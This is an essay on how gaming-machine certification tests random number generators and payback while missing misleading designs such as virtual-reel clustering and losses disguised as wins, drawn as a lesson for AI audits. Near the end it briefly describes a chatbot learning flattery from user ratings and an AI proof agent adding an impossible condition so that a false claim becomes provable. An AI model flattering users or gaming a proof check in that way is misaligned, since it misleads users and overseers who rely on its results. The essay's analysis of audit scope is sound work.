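# When AI audits certify the testable part and miss a harmful design: lessons from gaming machines

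## What a gaming-machine certificate tests

A gaming machine is a slot machine or similar device that takes a wager and pays according to chance. The player sees real or pictured reels stop, but in a computer-controlled machine, a program or device called a random number generator (RNG) produces the numbers that determine each outcome. Players cannot check that those numbers are fair or that the machine pays back as much as it should, so governments that license gambling want someone other than the manufacturer to examine a machine before the public plays it. Many of these governments rely on private testing laboratories.

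Nevada adopted its main regulation on gaming devices in 1989, the same year Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private laboratory in New Jersey, began testing machines. That long record of compulsory outside testing is relevant to AI systems, which outside bodies now examine too. Somebody has to decide what the examiners look at and what developers may claim after a system passes.

### From submission to approval

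The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), last revised in August 2026, sets out Nevada's procedure. The Nevada Gaming Control Board inspects machines, and the Commission adopts the regulations and decides the cases the Board refers to it. The Board's chair may approve a machine alone or put it before the full Board, which then makes a recommendation to the Commission.

Only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new machine. A registered independent laboratory inspects the device and gives its results to the manufacturer, which submits them to the Board. The laboratory includes a statement, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of its knowledge the product meets the state's gaming statute, regulations and technical standards. The Board may also require two working models and take them apart in its own laboratory. Staff there write a report that explains how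 the device operates but takes no position on approval. The manufacturer must certify under penalty of perjury that the explanation is correct. The chair may order a casino trial of up to 180 days before deciding.

The manufacturer pays for nearly all of this work. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions*, the laboratory and its client settle the laboratory's fees privately, and the Board bills manufacturers for its own inspection and travel time. The Nevada Gaming Commission has set several rules to address the conflict of interest. A laboratory may not hold a financial interest in a manufacturer or take part in designing a machine. It may sell consulting, but its advice must not state or imply how to design a machine. The Board must also approve the laboratory's test documents and methods in advance, so the manufacturer does not choose the test.

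Elsewhere, laboratories have more influence over the rules. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) publishes its own technical standard for gaming machines, GLI-11, and sells testing against it. According to *GLI Standards*, the company's list of current documents, each jurisdiction has the authority to set its own rules, and many use GLI's as a starting point. The Maine Gambling Control Board's *Slot Machine and Electronic Table Game Standards* (2021) incorporate GLI-11 version 3.0 by reference, which makes a private company's standard a legal requirement there.

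The industry had a large part in drafting that document. Gaming Laboratories International (2016) described sending the draft of version 3.0 to thousands of stakeholders and working through thousands of comments. The groups it named were regulators, suppliers, operators and trade associations. When it released version 2.1, Gaming Laboratories International (2011) assured readers that no existing technology would fall out of compliance. Nevada's process also favors the industry, though less strongly. Any interested party may comment on a proposed technical standard, but only licensed manufacturers and the larger licensed casinos have the formal right to object before the Commission.

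### The random number generator

The Maine Gambling Control Unit's *Beano/Bingo or Associated Equipment Technical Standards* contains the full text of GLI-11 version 3.0, which dates from September 2016 and is still the version on GLI's list. Comparing it with version 1.3, Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-11* (2000), shows what has changed since then.

Under version 3.0, the laboratory's engineers first check the source code for bias, programming errors, malicious code and undisclosed switches that could influence the result. They then run statistical tests on the numbers after the game has scaled, shuffled or otherwise mapped them. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, lists the relevant properties: statistical independence, uniform distribution over the range, and unpredictability.

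Distribution is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose an RNG should pick 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a tester makes 100 draws. Each number should come up about 25 times. The chi-square test measures how far the observed counts (O) differ from the expected counts (E) by adding up (O − E)² / E over the four numbers. The table shows two invented runs.

| Number drawn | Expected | Run A: count | Run A: (O − E)² / E | Run B: count | Run B: (O − E)² / E |
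|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 1.00 | 37 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 0.36 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 25 | 27 | 0.16 | 22 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 25 | 21 | 0.64 | 17 | 2.56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | **2.16** | 100 | **8.72** |

With four categories, the threshold at a 95% confidence level is 7.81, so run A passes easily and run B fails. A fair generator would exceed 7.81 by chance in about one run in twenty. The 95% is therefore how often a fair generator passes the test, not the probability that the generator being tested is fair.

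At a 99% confidence level the threshold rises to 11.34, and run B passes. For a single test on a fixed amount of data, 99% is more lenient than 95%, so fewer sound generators fail and more biased ones pass. Version 1.3 of the standard had a 95% level and version 3.0 has 99%, but version 3.0 makes up for the leniency by requiring enough data to detect significant deviations with high frequency. It also has the laboratory judge all its tests together, which is sensible because a sound generator that faced ten unrelated tests at 95% each would fail at least one about 40% of the time.

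Other American rules also use 99%. The federal rule in LegalFix's *Section 547.14* applies it to chi-square, runs and serial-correlation tests, and gives the example of a bingo game in which every possible set of five balls out of 75 must be equally likely. South Dakota applies it to each card, number or symbol position on a video lottery machine. But the definition of chi-squared analysis in the South Dakota Administrative Rules' *Software requirements for randomness testing* leaves out the division by the expected count. Anyone who followed it exactly would score run A at 54 and reject a healthy generator.

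A good chi-square score is not evidence that draws are independent. A generator that endlessly repeated 1, 2, 3, 4 would score a perfect zero, even though each draw would reveal the next. Laboratories look for such patterns with runs tests, which examine how values follow one another, and serial-correlation tests, which check whether one draw helps predict a later one.

Unpredictability is harder to establish from output alone. A software RNG is an algorithm, so anyone who knows the algorithm and its current internal state can compute the next result, however random the past results look. Version 3.0 therefore requires a starting value, or seed, from an uncontrolled and unpredictable event, and a change to the internal state between games. A generator of cryptographic strength, one that resists a skilled attacker who has read the source code, must meet separate requirements against attack.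 GLI lets each regulator decide whether to require that strength, and AGCO requires it in Ontario.

Each RNG selection must be equally likely, but where the game design specifies an uneven distribution, the final outcomes need only conform to that distribution. The expected counts in the chi-square formula then come from the design. If the manufacturer intends the top symbol to land once in 500 spins, the game passes when it lands about that often. The test detects departures from the design but doesn't assess whether the design is fair to players.

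### The payback percentage

The payback percentage is the share of all money wagered that a machine returns to players in the long run. Testers calculate it from the odds and the prizes. Take a machine that costs $1 a play and pays $2 on one play in five, $15 on one play in 50 and $200 on one play in 1,000. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 40, 30 and 20 cents, so the payback is 90%.

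The Nevada Gaming Commission requires a machine to return, on average, at least 75% of the money wagered on every bet it offers, so a manufacturer cannot offset a return below 75% on one-coin bets with a higher return on five-coin bets. The minimum in GLI-11 was already 75% in 2000 and has not changed since. It applies to each dollar wagered, and players usually wager their winnings again. Someone who starts with $100 on a machine that returns 75% and bets the whole balance five times will have, on average, about $24 left.

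Very different machines can have the same payback percentage. A $1 game that paid $900,000 on one play in a million and nothing otherwise would also have a payback of 90%, and almost everyone who tried it would lose every play. GLI-11 does limit extreme odds. In version 1.3, the highest advertised prize had to be winnable at least once in 50 million games. Version 3.0 covers every advertised prize that depends solely on chance, but it loosens the limit to one in 100 million and allows longer odds if the manufacturer prominently displays the actual odds.

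### Rules, awards and display

Certification covers a good deal of what the player sees. Version 1.3 barred certification of a machine whose printed or on-screen information was inaccurate or might cause confusion, and told laboratories to judge this by the standard of a "reasonable player". The corresponding section of version 3.0 has 22 lettered items. Rules and prize tables must be complete, unambiguous, and neither misleading nor unfair to the player. Symbols must be clear, and help screens must be available before a person pays. Elsewhere, version 3.0 requires a game that creates an illusion of skill to disclose in its help screens that the outcome is random. Both versions forbid a secondary decision, in which the machine chooses which losing picture to show after a loss has come up.

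Nevada requires a gaming machine to display eight kinds of information "in an accurate and non-misleading manner", including the rules of play, the cost of the wager, the amount paid on winning wagers and the game outcome. The last item is any other information a player needs to reasonably understand the outcome. The list does not mention the payback percentage or the odds of winning a particular prize.

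Certification checks more than random numbers, and some of the newest rules cover the pace of play. The Nevada Gaming Control Board proposed a wholesale rewrite of its standards in *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), then issued *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment Standard 1* (2026) in February. If a machine has an auto-play function, which places wagers on the player's behalf, the function must be off by default, and the machine must leave a reasonable time between games for the player to review the result or stop.

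### Software integrity

A certificate is of little use if the machine on the casino floor runs different software from the one the laboratory tested. Laboratories address this with hashes, short fingerprints that change when anyone alters a file. For Nevada, the laboratory supplies a signature for each relevant file as installed. It also attests that the source code it reviewed produced software materially identical to the version it tested.

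Under version 3.0, the machine must also verify its critical programs before it is available for play and after any processor reset. If the check fails, it stops, accepts no more credit and raises an alarm until an operator steps in. An inspector must be able to verify the software with an outside tool. The certificate therefore applies to a specific version of the program, and a manufacturer must get new approval to change the game's control software.

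### Where the line falls

The Nevada Gaming Commission defines a gaming machine's "control program" as the code that determines whether a wager wins or loses, including the code that maps random numbers onto symbols. The definition excludes graphics, sound and animation unless the player needs them to understand the game. If a manufacturer changes only those artistic elements, the change does not count as a "modification" under the regulation and does not need new approval as one. Yet sound and animation are a large part of how a player experiences a loss.

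The purposes GLI lists in version 3.0 include eliminating subjective criteria and testing only what affects the credibility and integrity of the device, for the player and for the collection of revenue. GLI says that public policy on gambling is a matter for each jurisdiction, and that health and safety, apart from specific exceptions, are the responsibility of the manufacturer, the purchaser and the operator.

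Nevada's regulators do keep some power over the rest. They must consider whether approval is consistent with the state's public policy, and they may not approve a machine with a theme based on a product marketed mainly to people under 21. But the current text of section 14.100 of Regulation 14 provides that approval "does not constitute certification of the device's safety".

The text does not support reading that sentence as an admission about addiction, because the regulation does not define safety. The Nevada Gaming Control Board separately forbids machines that present a physical, mechanical, electrical or fire hazard, so the disclaimer may be meant only to protect the state if an approved machine gives somebody a shock. But its wording is broad enough to cover harm from gambling. Either way, a manufacturer cannot cite Nevada's approval as an official finding that its machine is safe.

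### The same vocabulary in AI

A third-party evaluation of an AI system is a test or review by a body that did not build it. The evaluation is an audit if the evaluator applies stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A certification is a formal statement that something meets a named standard. An audit's scope defines what it examines, which harms it considers, which criteria it applies, and what it leaves out.

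The chi-square test is a component test, which tests one part or property of a system. An AI equivalent is a bias ratio for a hiring program, which compares the rates at which it recommends men and women. System-level design is the effect the whole product is built to have on its users, including the measure its makers optimise it for. For a companion chatbot, that measure might be the hours people spend talking to it. An auditor could confirm that the chatbot leaks no private data and treats all groups of users alike, yet never ask about those hours.

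In the comparison with AI audits, the RNG corresponds to the testable property, and the payout and display design corresponds to what the product is built to do. The match is imperfect because gaming laboratories also examine parts of that design. They calculate the payback, read the code that maps numbers onto symbols and check the help screens. But they check these parts only against written rules, and none of the tests described above measures how the finished machine affects the player. Manufacturers were therefore able to use virtual reels, which are hidden lists of stops that determine the true odds, and near misses, which are losing results that look close to a win.

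## How a certified machine can still mislead its player

In a mechanical slot machine, the reels the player watched also determined the odds. A reel commonly had 22 stops, and each was equally likely to land on the payline, the line across the window where a winning combination has to appear. A patient player could count the symbols going by and work out the chance of a jackpot. Manufacturers of computer-controlled machines kept the reels, but the reels no longer determine the odds. The computer draws the result first and then turns the reels to the matching position.

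### Virtual reels

*Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) explains the method with a sample game that Wilson, an employee of the manufacturer IGT, published in a trade magazine. Each of the three visible reels has 22 stops, two of which show the most valuable symbol, the Double 7. Behind each visible reel is a virtual reel, a hidden list of 64 stops. The RNG picks a number from 1 to 64, and a table converts that number into one of the 22 visible stops.

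The game's designer fills in the table. On the first reel, seven numbers lead to one of the Double Bars, a lower-paying symbol, while only one number leads to each Double 7. Double 7s take up 2 of the 22 visible stops, or 9.1%, but land on the payline in only 2 of 64 spins on average, or 3.1%.

The jackpot requires a Double 7 on all three reels, so the gap between the apparent and actual odds grows with each reel. Going by the visible stops in Wilson's game, the chance is 2/22 × 2/22 × 2/22, or 1 in 1,331. But the first two virtual reels each have two Double 7s among 64 stops, and the third has three. The actual chance is therefore 2/64 × 2/64 × 3/64, or about 1 in 21,845, which makes the jackpot about 16 times less likely than it appears.

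In *Slot machine structural characteristics*, Harrigan (2007) also calculated what this game would pay if the visible reels set the odds. Betting one coin would return 185% of the money wagered, and betting three coins, which brings a jackpot bonus, would return 297%. The real figures are 85.6% and 92.5%. Few players would ever do this calculation, so the percentages measure how far the display departs from the odds, not what players believe.

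### Clustering

The window usually also shows the symbols just above and below the payline, and the designer can use the same table to influence what appears there. On Wilson's first reel, 29 of the 64 virtual stops lead to the visible reel's 11 blank positions. Four of those positions are next to a Double 7, and 16 of the 29 stops lead to them. Whenever one of those 16 comes up, the payline shows a blank with a Double 7 directly above or below it.

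This technique, called clustering, maps many virtual stops to the blanks beside a top symbol, so that the symbol often appears just off the payline. In Harrigan's other example, a reel has 72 virtual stops, with one for the top symbol and five for the blank on each side of it. In 72 spins, the symbol lands on average once on the payline and ten times just above or below it. If every visible position had equal weight, the symbol would appear just off the payline only twice for each time it landed on it.

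| Reel | Top symbol on the payline | Top symbol just above or below | Appearances just off the payline for each one on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 stops, evenly weighted, two top symbols | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 4 in 22 (18.2%) | 2 |
| Wilson's first reel, 64 virtual stops | 2 in 64 (3.1%) | 16 in 64 (25.0%) | 8 |
| Harrigan's second example, 72 virtual stops | 1 in 72 (1.4%) | 10 in 72 (13.9%) | 10 |

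Adding the two middle columns gives the share of spins that show a Double 7 anywhere in the window. That share is 18 of 64 spins, or 28%, on Wilson's reel and 6 of 22, or 27%, on the evenly weighted reel. The player sees the top symbol about as often as on an old mechanical machine, but much less often on the line that pays.

Some of the excess comes from making the top symbol rare. If Wilson had spread the 29 blank stops evenly over the 11 blank positions, the ratio would still have been about 5; clustering raised it to 8. But a virtual reel does not have to produce any excess. As Harrigan pointed out, a regulator could require exactly one blank stop on each side of every paying symbol. Designers would then have to change the other symbols and the prizes to keep the payback they wanted.

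### Why the tests do not catch it

The RNG test applies to the numbers drawn from 1 to 64, and the conversion table doesn't affect those draws. A designer could move every blank stop next to a Double 7 and the chi-square score would stay the same.

Testing the numbers again after mapping doesn't reveal the misleading design, because the test takes its expected counts from that design. On Wilson's first reel, the design calls for about 200 Double 7s on the payline in 6,400 spins, while a player judging by the visible reel would expect about 582. The machine passes if it produces close to 200, whether or not its reel is clustered, just as a machine with an evenly weighted reel passes if it produces close to 582.

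The payback calculation also fails to detect clustering. A blank pays nothing wherever it sits on the reel, so moving blank stops leaves the payback percentage unchanged. Wilson's game returns at least 85.6% on every bet, well above the 75% minimum. Harrigan recalled the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1953 argument that almost hitting the jackpot makes another play more likely and costs the machine's owner nothing.

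Two of Nevada's rules did not prevent the problem, although they look as if they should have. In the 2006 text that Harrigan quoted, the first rule required the probability of a symbol appearing in a given position to be constant. Wilson's reel meets this requirement because the Double 7 appears just above the payline with a probability of 8 in 64 on every spin, but the rule did not require that probability to match what the reel suggests. The second rule required the machine to display an accurate representation of the game outcome. Regulators accepted that it did, presumably because the payline shows the combination that the computer drew.

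### Losses disguised as wins

A second design depends on sound and light. In a loss disguised as a win, the machine pays out less than the player bet but presents the payout as a win. If a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, for a total of $1, and one line pays 40 cents, the player loses 60 cents. The machine still flashes the line, plays its winning tune and adds 40 cents to the player's balance.

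A one-line machine can't celebrate a loss as a win if its smallest prize is at least as large as the bet. A 20-line machine does so whenever a spin pays something, but less than 20 times the bet per line. The random number generator is sound, the payback calculation correctly counts the payout as money returned, and the prize table is correct. Only the celebration is misleading, and Nevada's definition of a control program leaves out most sound and animation. Yet a tester could detect the problem by checking whether the machine celebrates payouts smaller than the bet. Some regulators have since banned such celebrations.

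### How Nevada drew the line

Virtual reels let manufacturers offer larger jackpots. Three mechanical reels with 22 stops each have only 10,648 combinations, so the jackpot has to come up at least once in 10,648 plays on average, which limits its size. Inge Telnaes patented virtual reels in 1984 as a way around this limit. Telnaes wrote in the patent that it was important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". By 1997, more than 80% of spinning-reel machines used virtual reels, according to a testing-laboratory executive whom Harrigan quoted.

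The Nevada Gaming Control Board had considered virtual reels in 1983. A company called Elsinore was testing 44 nickel machines at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, each with 88 virtual stops per reel and a $2,500 jackpot, or 50,000 nickels. On 22-stop reels, at a nickel a play, that jackpot would cost the casino at least 4.7 times the total wagered. With 88 stops, the designer can make it as rare as one play in 681,472, which lowers the cost to about 7% of the total wagered. Elsinore's president told the Board that some customers wanted the chance of a very large prize, and Elsinore could not have offered this one on ordinary reels.

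Rival manufacturers objected to the display. Even Colin Foster of Casino Electronics, who worked in the industry, had taken the visible reels as a guide to the odds. When he saw the $2,500 jackpot, he concluded that the casino must have made a mistake and advised a visiting relative to play that machine. Bally's distributor in Nevada wrote that if a reel has four sevens but plays as if it had one, "the player is being visually misled". Ray Pike, counsel for IGT, objected separately to jackpot symbols appearing above and below the payline more often than they should, which he called false advertising.

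The same companies said they would follow if the Board allowed it. Bally promised to design virtual-reel machines if the market demanded them. Pike told the Board that showing extra jackpot symbols around the payline would be a "competitive advantage" and that IGT would certainly want to offer it. The Board heard that Elsinore's machines did not show extra jackpot symbols this way, and it approved virtual reels unanimously.

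Explaining his vote, Board member Hyte said he saw "a perception problem, not necessarily a deception problem", and thought video machines already on the market had a worse one. He was reassured that a player who studied the symbols above and below the payline would see roughly the proportions of a regular 22-stop machine. But such a player would have been badly misled about the odds, as the figures for Wilson's reel show. Hyte also opposed posting the odds on machines, provided the Board could control matters through approval.

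The promise of bigger jackpots only partly explains the use of virtual reels. Harrigan looked at seven later games with virtual reels. Four had published jackpots, none of which paid more than 1,000 credits on a one-coin bet, although the odds of winning them ranged from 1 in 46,656 to 1 in 262,144. Those manufacturers could have offered the same jackpots on ordinary 22-stop reels, where a 1,000-credit prize that came up once in 10,648 plays would take only about 9% of the money wagered.

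#### The Universal case

The question arose again in Nevada in 1988, over machines made by Universal, a Japanese-owned company. These machines first determined whether the player had won. After a loss, they selected a losing combination to show from a table, and they often put high-paying symbols on the payline itself. That October the Los Angeles Times reported that Nevada had 15,000 Universal machines and that Atlantic City had already banned near-miss machines.

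In 1989 the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 that Universal had gone too far and ordered it to alter its machines by the end of the year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, all sides at the hearing agreed that almost every slot machine misled players to some degree. Pike, again speaking for IGT, acknowledged "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, a practice he had called false advertising six years earlier. IGT argued that it had never "toyed with the pay line". Universal's lawyer replied that a machine either misleads or it doesn't, and that a leading competitor stood to gain from the ruling.

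Ed Allen, who headed the Board's laboratory, defended the distinction by arguing that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting the symbols that land on the payline. This works on Wilson's first reel. In 200 spins the Double 7 would land about 6 times, against about 18 on an evenly weighted reel, and a player who kept a tally would notice the difference. On a Universal machine the tally would have been wrong, because the computer chose the losing symbols for their effect on the player. The rule therefore protected players who kept records but did little for those who watched the whole window, as most people do.

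The Commission allowed clustering to continue even though Allen had described in detail how manufacturers placed most of a reel's blanks beside the 7s. The Board's lawyer defended the resulting near misses as a consequence of offering larger jackpots. The lawyer was right that rare top symbols tend to raise the ratio, but wrong to treat the near misses as unavoidable, since the designer decides where the blank stops go. One commissioner noted that nearly every machine in the state had near misses of some kind and hoped the Commission "would not tinker with that". It is hard to know how much the principle influenced the Commission and how much the cost of altering nearly every machine in Nevada did, when Universal's machines were just under 10% of the total.

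In 2006, the Commission's ban on a "variable secondary decision" was subsection 3 of section 14.040 of Regulation 14. The Nevada Gaming Commission (2026) amended that section in February 2026, so the 2006 numbering and wording may not match current law. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's January 2026 draft of the technical standards also addresses misleading losses. In bonus rounds where a player picks among hidden prizes, the draft bars a machine from revealing a losing result that the player had no chance of picking.

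### Where other regulators drew it

Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) once set a numerical limit on near misses. Its GLI-11 standard included an "award symbol ratio" of 9:1 until version 1.3, released in November 2000. GLI removed the limit because, according to the revision notes, it "inhibited one type of technology disproportionately to all the others". GLI did not name the technology, but a limit on near misses would mainly affect machines that use virtual reels. Any effective limit would have been similarly uneven, because it would have most restricted the machines that produced the most near misses.

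The revision notes also don't specify which appearances the 9:1 limit counted. Harrigan reported that the industry gives the 72-stop reel an award symbol ratio of 5, which counts appearances on only one side of the payline. By that method, a top symbol could have appeared nine times above the payline and nine times below it, or 18 in all, for each time it landed on it. If GLI counted both sides together, the 72-stop reel would have had a ratio of 10 and failed.

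Version 1.3 kept the heading "No Near Miss", but the rule beneath it banned only the secondary decision. GLI added that this would make it impossible to simulate a near miss in which the top symbol rarely lands on the payline but frequently appears above or below it. Clustering produces this effect without a secondary decision, so a regulator who relied on GLI's statement would have wrongly believed that the standard had dealt with the problem.

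The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario's *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards* (2019) allow virtual reels as long as every virtual stop is equally likely and every displayed symbol has some chance of landing. They also keep a numerical limit for one-line games, where the symbols for the top award may appear next to the payline at most 12 times, on average, for each time they appear on it. The rule refers to symbols "adjacent" to the line, which most naturally means counting those above and below together. For multi-line games, the ratio is of appearances off every payline to appearances on any of them.

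An evenly weighted reel has a ratio of 2, so Ontario's limit of 12 allows up to six times as many near misses as the visible reel would produce. The rule covers only top-award symbols that are fully visible, so a designer may cluster the second-best symbol without limit, and half a jackpot symbol at the edge of the window does not count. The same standards separately require that reel spins not mislead the player. If the regulator enforced that requirement strictly, the reel rule would be hard to explain, so 12 is probably the ratio it tolerates in practice.

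Australia and New Zealand's 2007 national standard, which Harrigan quoted, banned misleading or deceptive displays of a result instead of setting a numerical limit. Its example was that a display "must not improperly indicate a near-miss". This rule covers clustering, secondary decisions and methods nobody has thought of yet. But a laboratory has to decide what "improperly" means, and two laboratories could disagree about the same reel.

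New Zealand's *Gaming Machine Technical Standards*, published in the New Zealand Gazette in 2003, required the mapping from random numbers to symbols to be linear, and the mapped symbols to have the same distribution as the numbers behind them. A spinning-reel game also had to have the same outcome probabilities as the physical model it was based on. This extended to reels a principle long applied to other games by Nevada and GLI. Under their rules, a video poker machine has to deal cards with the odds of a real deck, and a simulated roulette wheel with 38 pockets has to land on each number once in 38 spins on average. The New Zealand standards mix "should" and "must", so it is uncertain how strictly inspectors enforced them.

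| Rule | What it limits | Wilson's first reel (ratio of 8) | 72-stop reel (ratio of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada after 1989 | Choosing which result to show after the draw | Passes | Passes |
| GLI-11 before version 1.3 | Award symbol ratio of 9:1, counting method unstated | Passes | Passes if one side counts, fails if both do |
| Ontario | Top-award symbols next to the payline, 12 for each one on it | Passes | Passes |
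| Australia and New Zealand, 2007 | Misleading displays, including improper near misses | A matter of judgment | A matter of judgment |
| New Zealand, 2003 | Uneven mapping of numbers onto symbols | Fails | Fails |

Even the strict New Zealand rule allows a misleading design. A designer can put more top symbols on the first two reels than on the third, which according to the Los Angeles Times was already common in the 1980s. On three evenly weighted 32-stop reels with four, four and one top symbols, the first two reels both show the symbol once in 64 spins on average, and the third then fails to match them 31 times out of 32. The mapping is perfectly linear, but on those spins a player who watches the reels stop one after another sees a jackpot fall through at the last moment.

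### A test nobody had to run

Clustering was easy to measure. Manufacturers list each game's virtual stops and prizes in a document called a par sheet. To get the ratio, a tester adds the virtual stops on either side of the top symbol and divides by the symbol's own stops. For Wilson's first reel, that is 16 divided by 2, or 8. The calculation is simpler than the chi-square test, and it needs no sampling because the par sheet gives the exact figures.

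Harrigan observed that regulators must have known about these distortions because the par sheets show them, and the Nevada transcripts confirm that regulators had heard about clustering by 1989. Clustering stayed outside the certificate because regulators decided, with industry representatives present, that it was acceptable, not because laboratories had no way to check it.

The ratio measures how far a display departs from the odds, not whether that departure makes people gamble more. When Harrigan wrote in 2007, no published study had examined clustering itself, although several had tested near misses on the payline. Someone also has to judge whether the limit should be 2, 9 or 12, because arithmetic alone cannot settle it. A laboratory could still have reported the ratio without setting a limit, so that regulators and the public could see how far each machine's display departed from its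 odds.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In an AI product, the part most like the conversion table is the one that turns a model's output into what a person sees. In a video feed, that is the ranking formula, which could favor the videos that keep people watching longest even if the recommendation model passes every test.

Competition may also affect AI companies as it did gaming machine makers. At a 1983 hearing, Bally and IGT objected to a misleading display but said they would sell it if their rivals could. An AI company that dislikes a manipulative feature faces a similar choice when a competitor gains users with it. If the audit doesn't cover the feature, the company gets no credit for leaving it out.

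The comparison with AI is weaker on intent. Somebody at a slot-machine company typed the number of blank stops into a table, but much of what an AI model does comes out of training, and its developers may not have planned it. For example, developers who train a chatbot on users' ratings may produce one that flatters people, because people tend to rate flattery highly. An auditor would find no line of code that specifies flattery and would have to look for it in the chatbot's behavior. However, people choose the training measure, and a company can usually document that choice. An auditor can ask why the developers chose ratings and whether they checked what else the ratings rewarded.

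A gaming machine is also small enough to examine completely. Wilson's game has 64 × 64 × 64, or 262,144, equally likely results, and a computer can list every one with its prize and its picture. A chatbot has too many possible conversations to list, so testers have to sample them, and a harmful pattern may appear only with certain users or after weeks of use. For many AI harms, testers therefore can't calculate an exact ratio like Harrigan's and can at best give an estimate with a margin of error.

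Another difference is that approval of a gaming machine covers a particular version of its software, whereas an AI company can update a service used by millions of people overnight. This gap has narrowed, since some gaming machines now run from a central server. For these, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's January 2026 draft requires the server to check at least once every 24 hours that its control programs are authentic copies of approved ones. The system must also log who adds, removes or alters a program on the server, when and why. An AI company could keep a similar log. Getting outside approval for each change would be much harder, because even a small change to a model can affect its behavior in ways that take weeks to test.

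Outside evaluators of AI systems also often get much less access than gaming regulators, who can demand source code and working machines. Sometimes evaluators can only send questions and read the answers. Even with all of a model's parameters, an evaluator could not read its purpose from them the way a tester reads a 64-row table. Wider access would help AI auditors, but Nevada's regulators had nearly complete access in 1989 and still allowed clustering. They knew what the machines did and chose not to test for it.

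## The case for certifying only what can be verified

People who favor narrow certification can accept the whole history of Nevada's decision to leave clustering out of its tests without concluding that auditing failed. The laboratories checked each machine against the written rules and reported the results, while the state's regulators decided what the rules allowed. If the regulators decided badly, the state should have changed the rules rather than have a testing company apply its own idea of a fair game.

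On this view, an auditor should certify a claim only if it can be checked by a method that gives every competent user the same answer. GLI's stated aim of eliminating subjective criteria comes close to this position. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that a coding model should have to supply a mathematical proof that its program works, because a proof is "a correctness guarantee that holds across the entire input domain". That argument is about how to measure coding ability, and limiting audits of AI products to what such methods can check is a further step.

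### The same answer from every auditor

Two laboratories that run a chi-square test on the same 100 draws will get the same score. If a regulator asked them whether a slot machine tempts people unfairly, they might disagree, and the manufacturer could then hire the more lenient one. Mökander (2023) warned in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that without a shared understanding of what an ethics audit is, a company's claim to have had one is hard to verify and may give a false sense of security. Mökander wanted to improve such audits rather than abandon them, but the warning also supports limiting certification to agreed tests.

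Formal proofs are the extreme case of repeatability. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that a proof checker is a small program, itself verified, that "will reject any invalid proof". This holds whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote the proof, and anyone who doubts the result can run the checker again.

But an audit can be useful without being fully reproducible. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports on AI agents that audited code connecting the programming language Rust to C and C++. The audits were only partly reproducible, and several together found more bugs than any single one. A regulator who accepted only reproducible methods would lose those extra findings.

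A defender of narrow certification can answer that finding a flaw and confirming it are separate jobs. An agent might find a flaw on only one attempt in five, but once it has produced an input that crashes the program, anybody can run it and see the crash. This answer works for flaws that can be demonstrated on request, but it does not help an auditor who has searched and found nothing, because the next search might succeed.

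Repeatability also cannot explain why the certificate did not cover clustering, because any two laboratories would calculate the same ratio of 8 for the first reel of Wilson's sample game.

### Knowing in advance what passes

A manufacturer spends money on a design long before a laboratory sees it. In Ontario, a designer can use the list of virtual stops to check whether a one-line game stays within the limit of 12 near misses. Under the Australian and New Zealand rule against "improperly" indicating a near miss, the designer has to guess. A wrong guess can be expensive, as it was for Universal when Nevada ordered it to alter its machines. Similarly, the maker of a hiring program can calculate a bias ratio before selling it, but a developer whose chatbot must not "encourage unhealthy attachment" would have to guess whether it complies.

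Yet a firm that knows exactly what passes also knows how far it can go. Ontario limits clustering around the top symbol, but a designer can cluster the second-best symbol instead. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI-written proofs. An agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove.

In an example from another research team, an AI system had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The system added a condition that x must be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, a statement about cases that cannot occur counts as true, because no case can contradict it. The added condition therefore made the false claim provable, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

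Legislators can close such a gap by amending the rule, and every firm then knows the new limit. That is fairer than leaving the limit vague and punishing firms that misjudge it. But this depends on someone wanting the amendment, and Nevada's regulators did not. Firms also don't need complete certainty to do business. Manufacturers have submitted machines for years under GLI's ban on misleading rules and prize tables, which laboratories must use judgment to apply.

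### Who decides what to allow

How strongly a gambling machine may tempt its players is a question about public health, tax revenue and people's freedom to spend their own money. Engineers at a testing laboratory are unelected and have no special authority to settle it. Supporters of narrow certification therefore argue that legislators should set the rules and auditors should check compliance.

Software verification divides the work in a similar way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that parts of a data-compression library handle memory safely. Over 1,595 sessions, the agents wrote the proofs and a program called Rocq checked them. People kept authority over the specifications, the formal statements of what the code must do. In an audit, the legislator would write the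 specification.

In gaming, however, the laboratory sometimes writes the rules, as GLI did for Maine. It has then already made policy, even if it says that policy is for governments. Someone who favors narrow certification can agree and conclude that governments should draft their own rules, not that laboratories should have even more discretion. But laboratories should still be free to report what they see. Publishing a machine's near-miss ratio leaves the decision to legislators, who are unlikely to regulate the ratio if they have never seen it.

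Supporters of certifying only what can be verified also worry about capture, in which an industry gains control over those who are supposed to check it. Manufacturers pay the laboratories, so if approval depended on a laboratory's opinion of a design, a strict laboratory would lose customers to a lenient one. A laboratory has less room to be lenient with a chi-square test, because a regulator can repeat the calculation.

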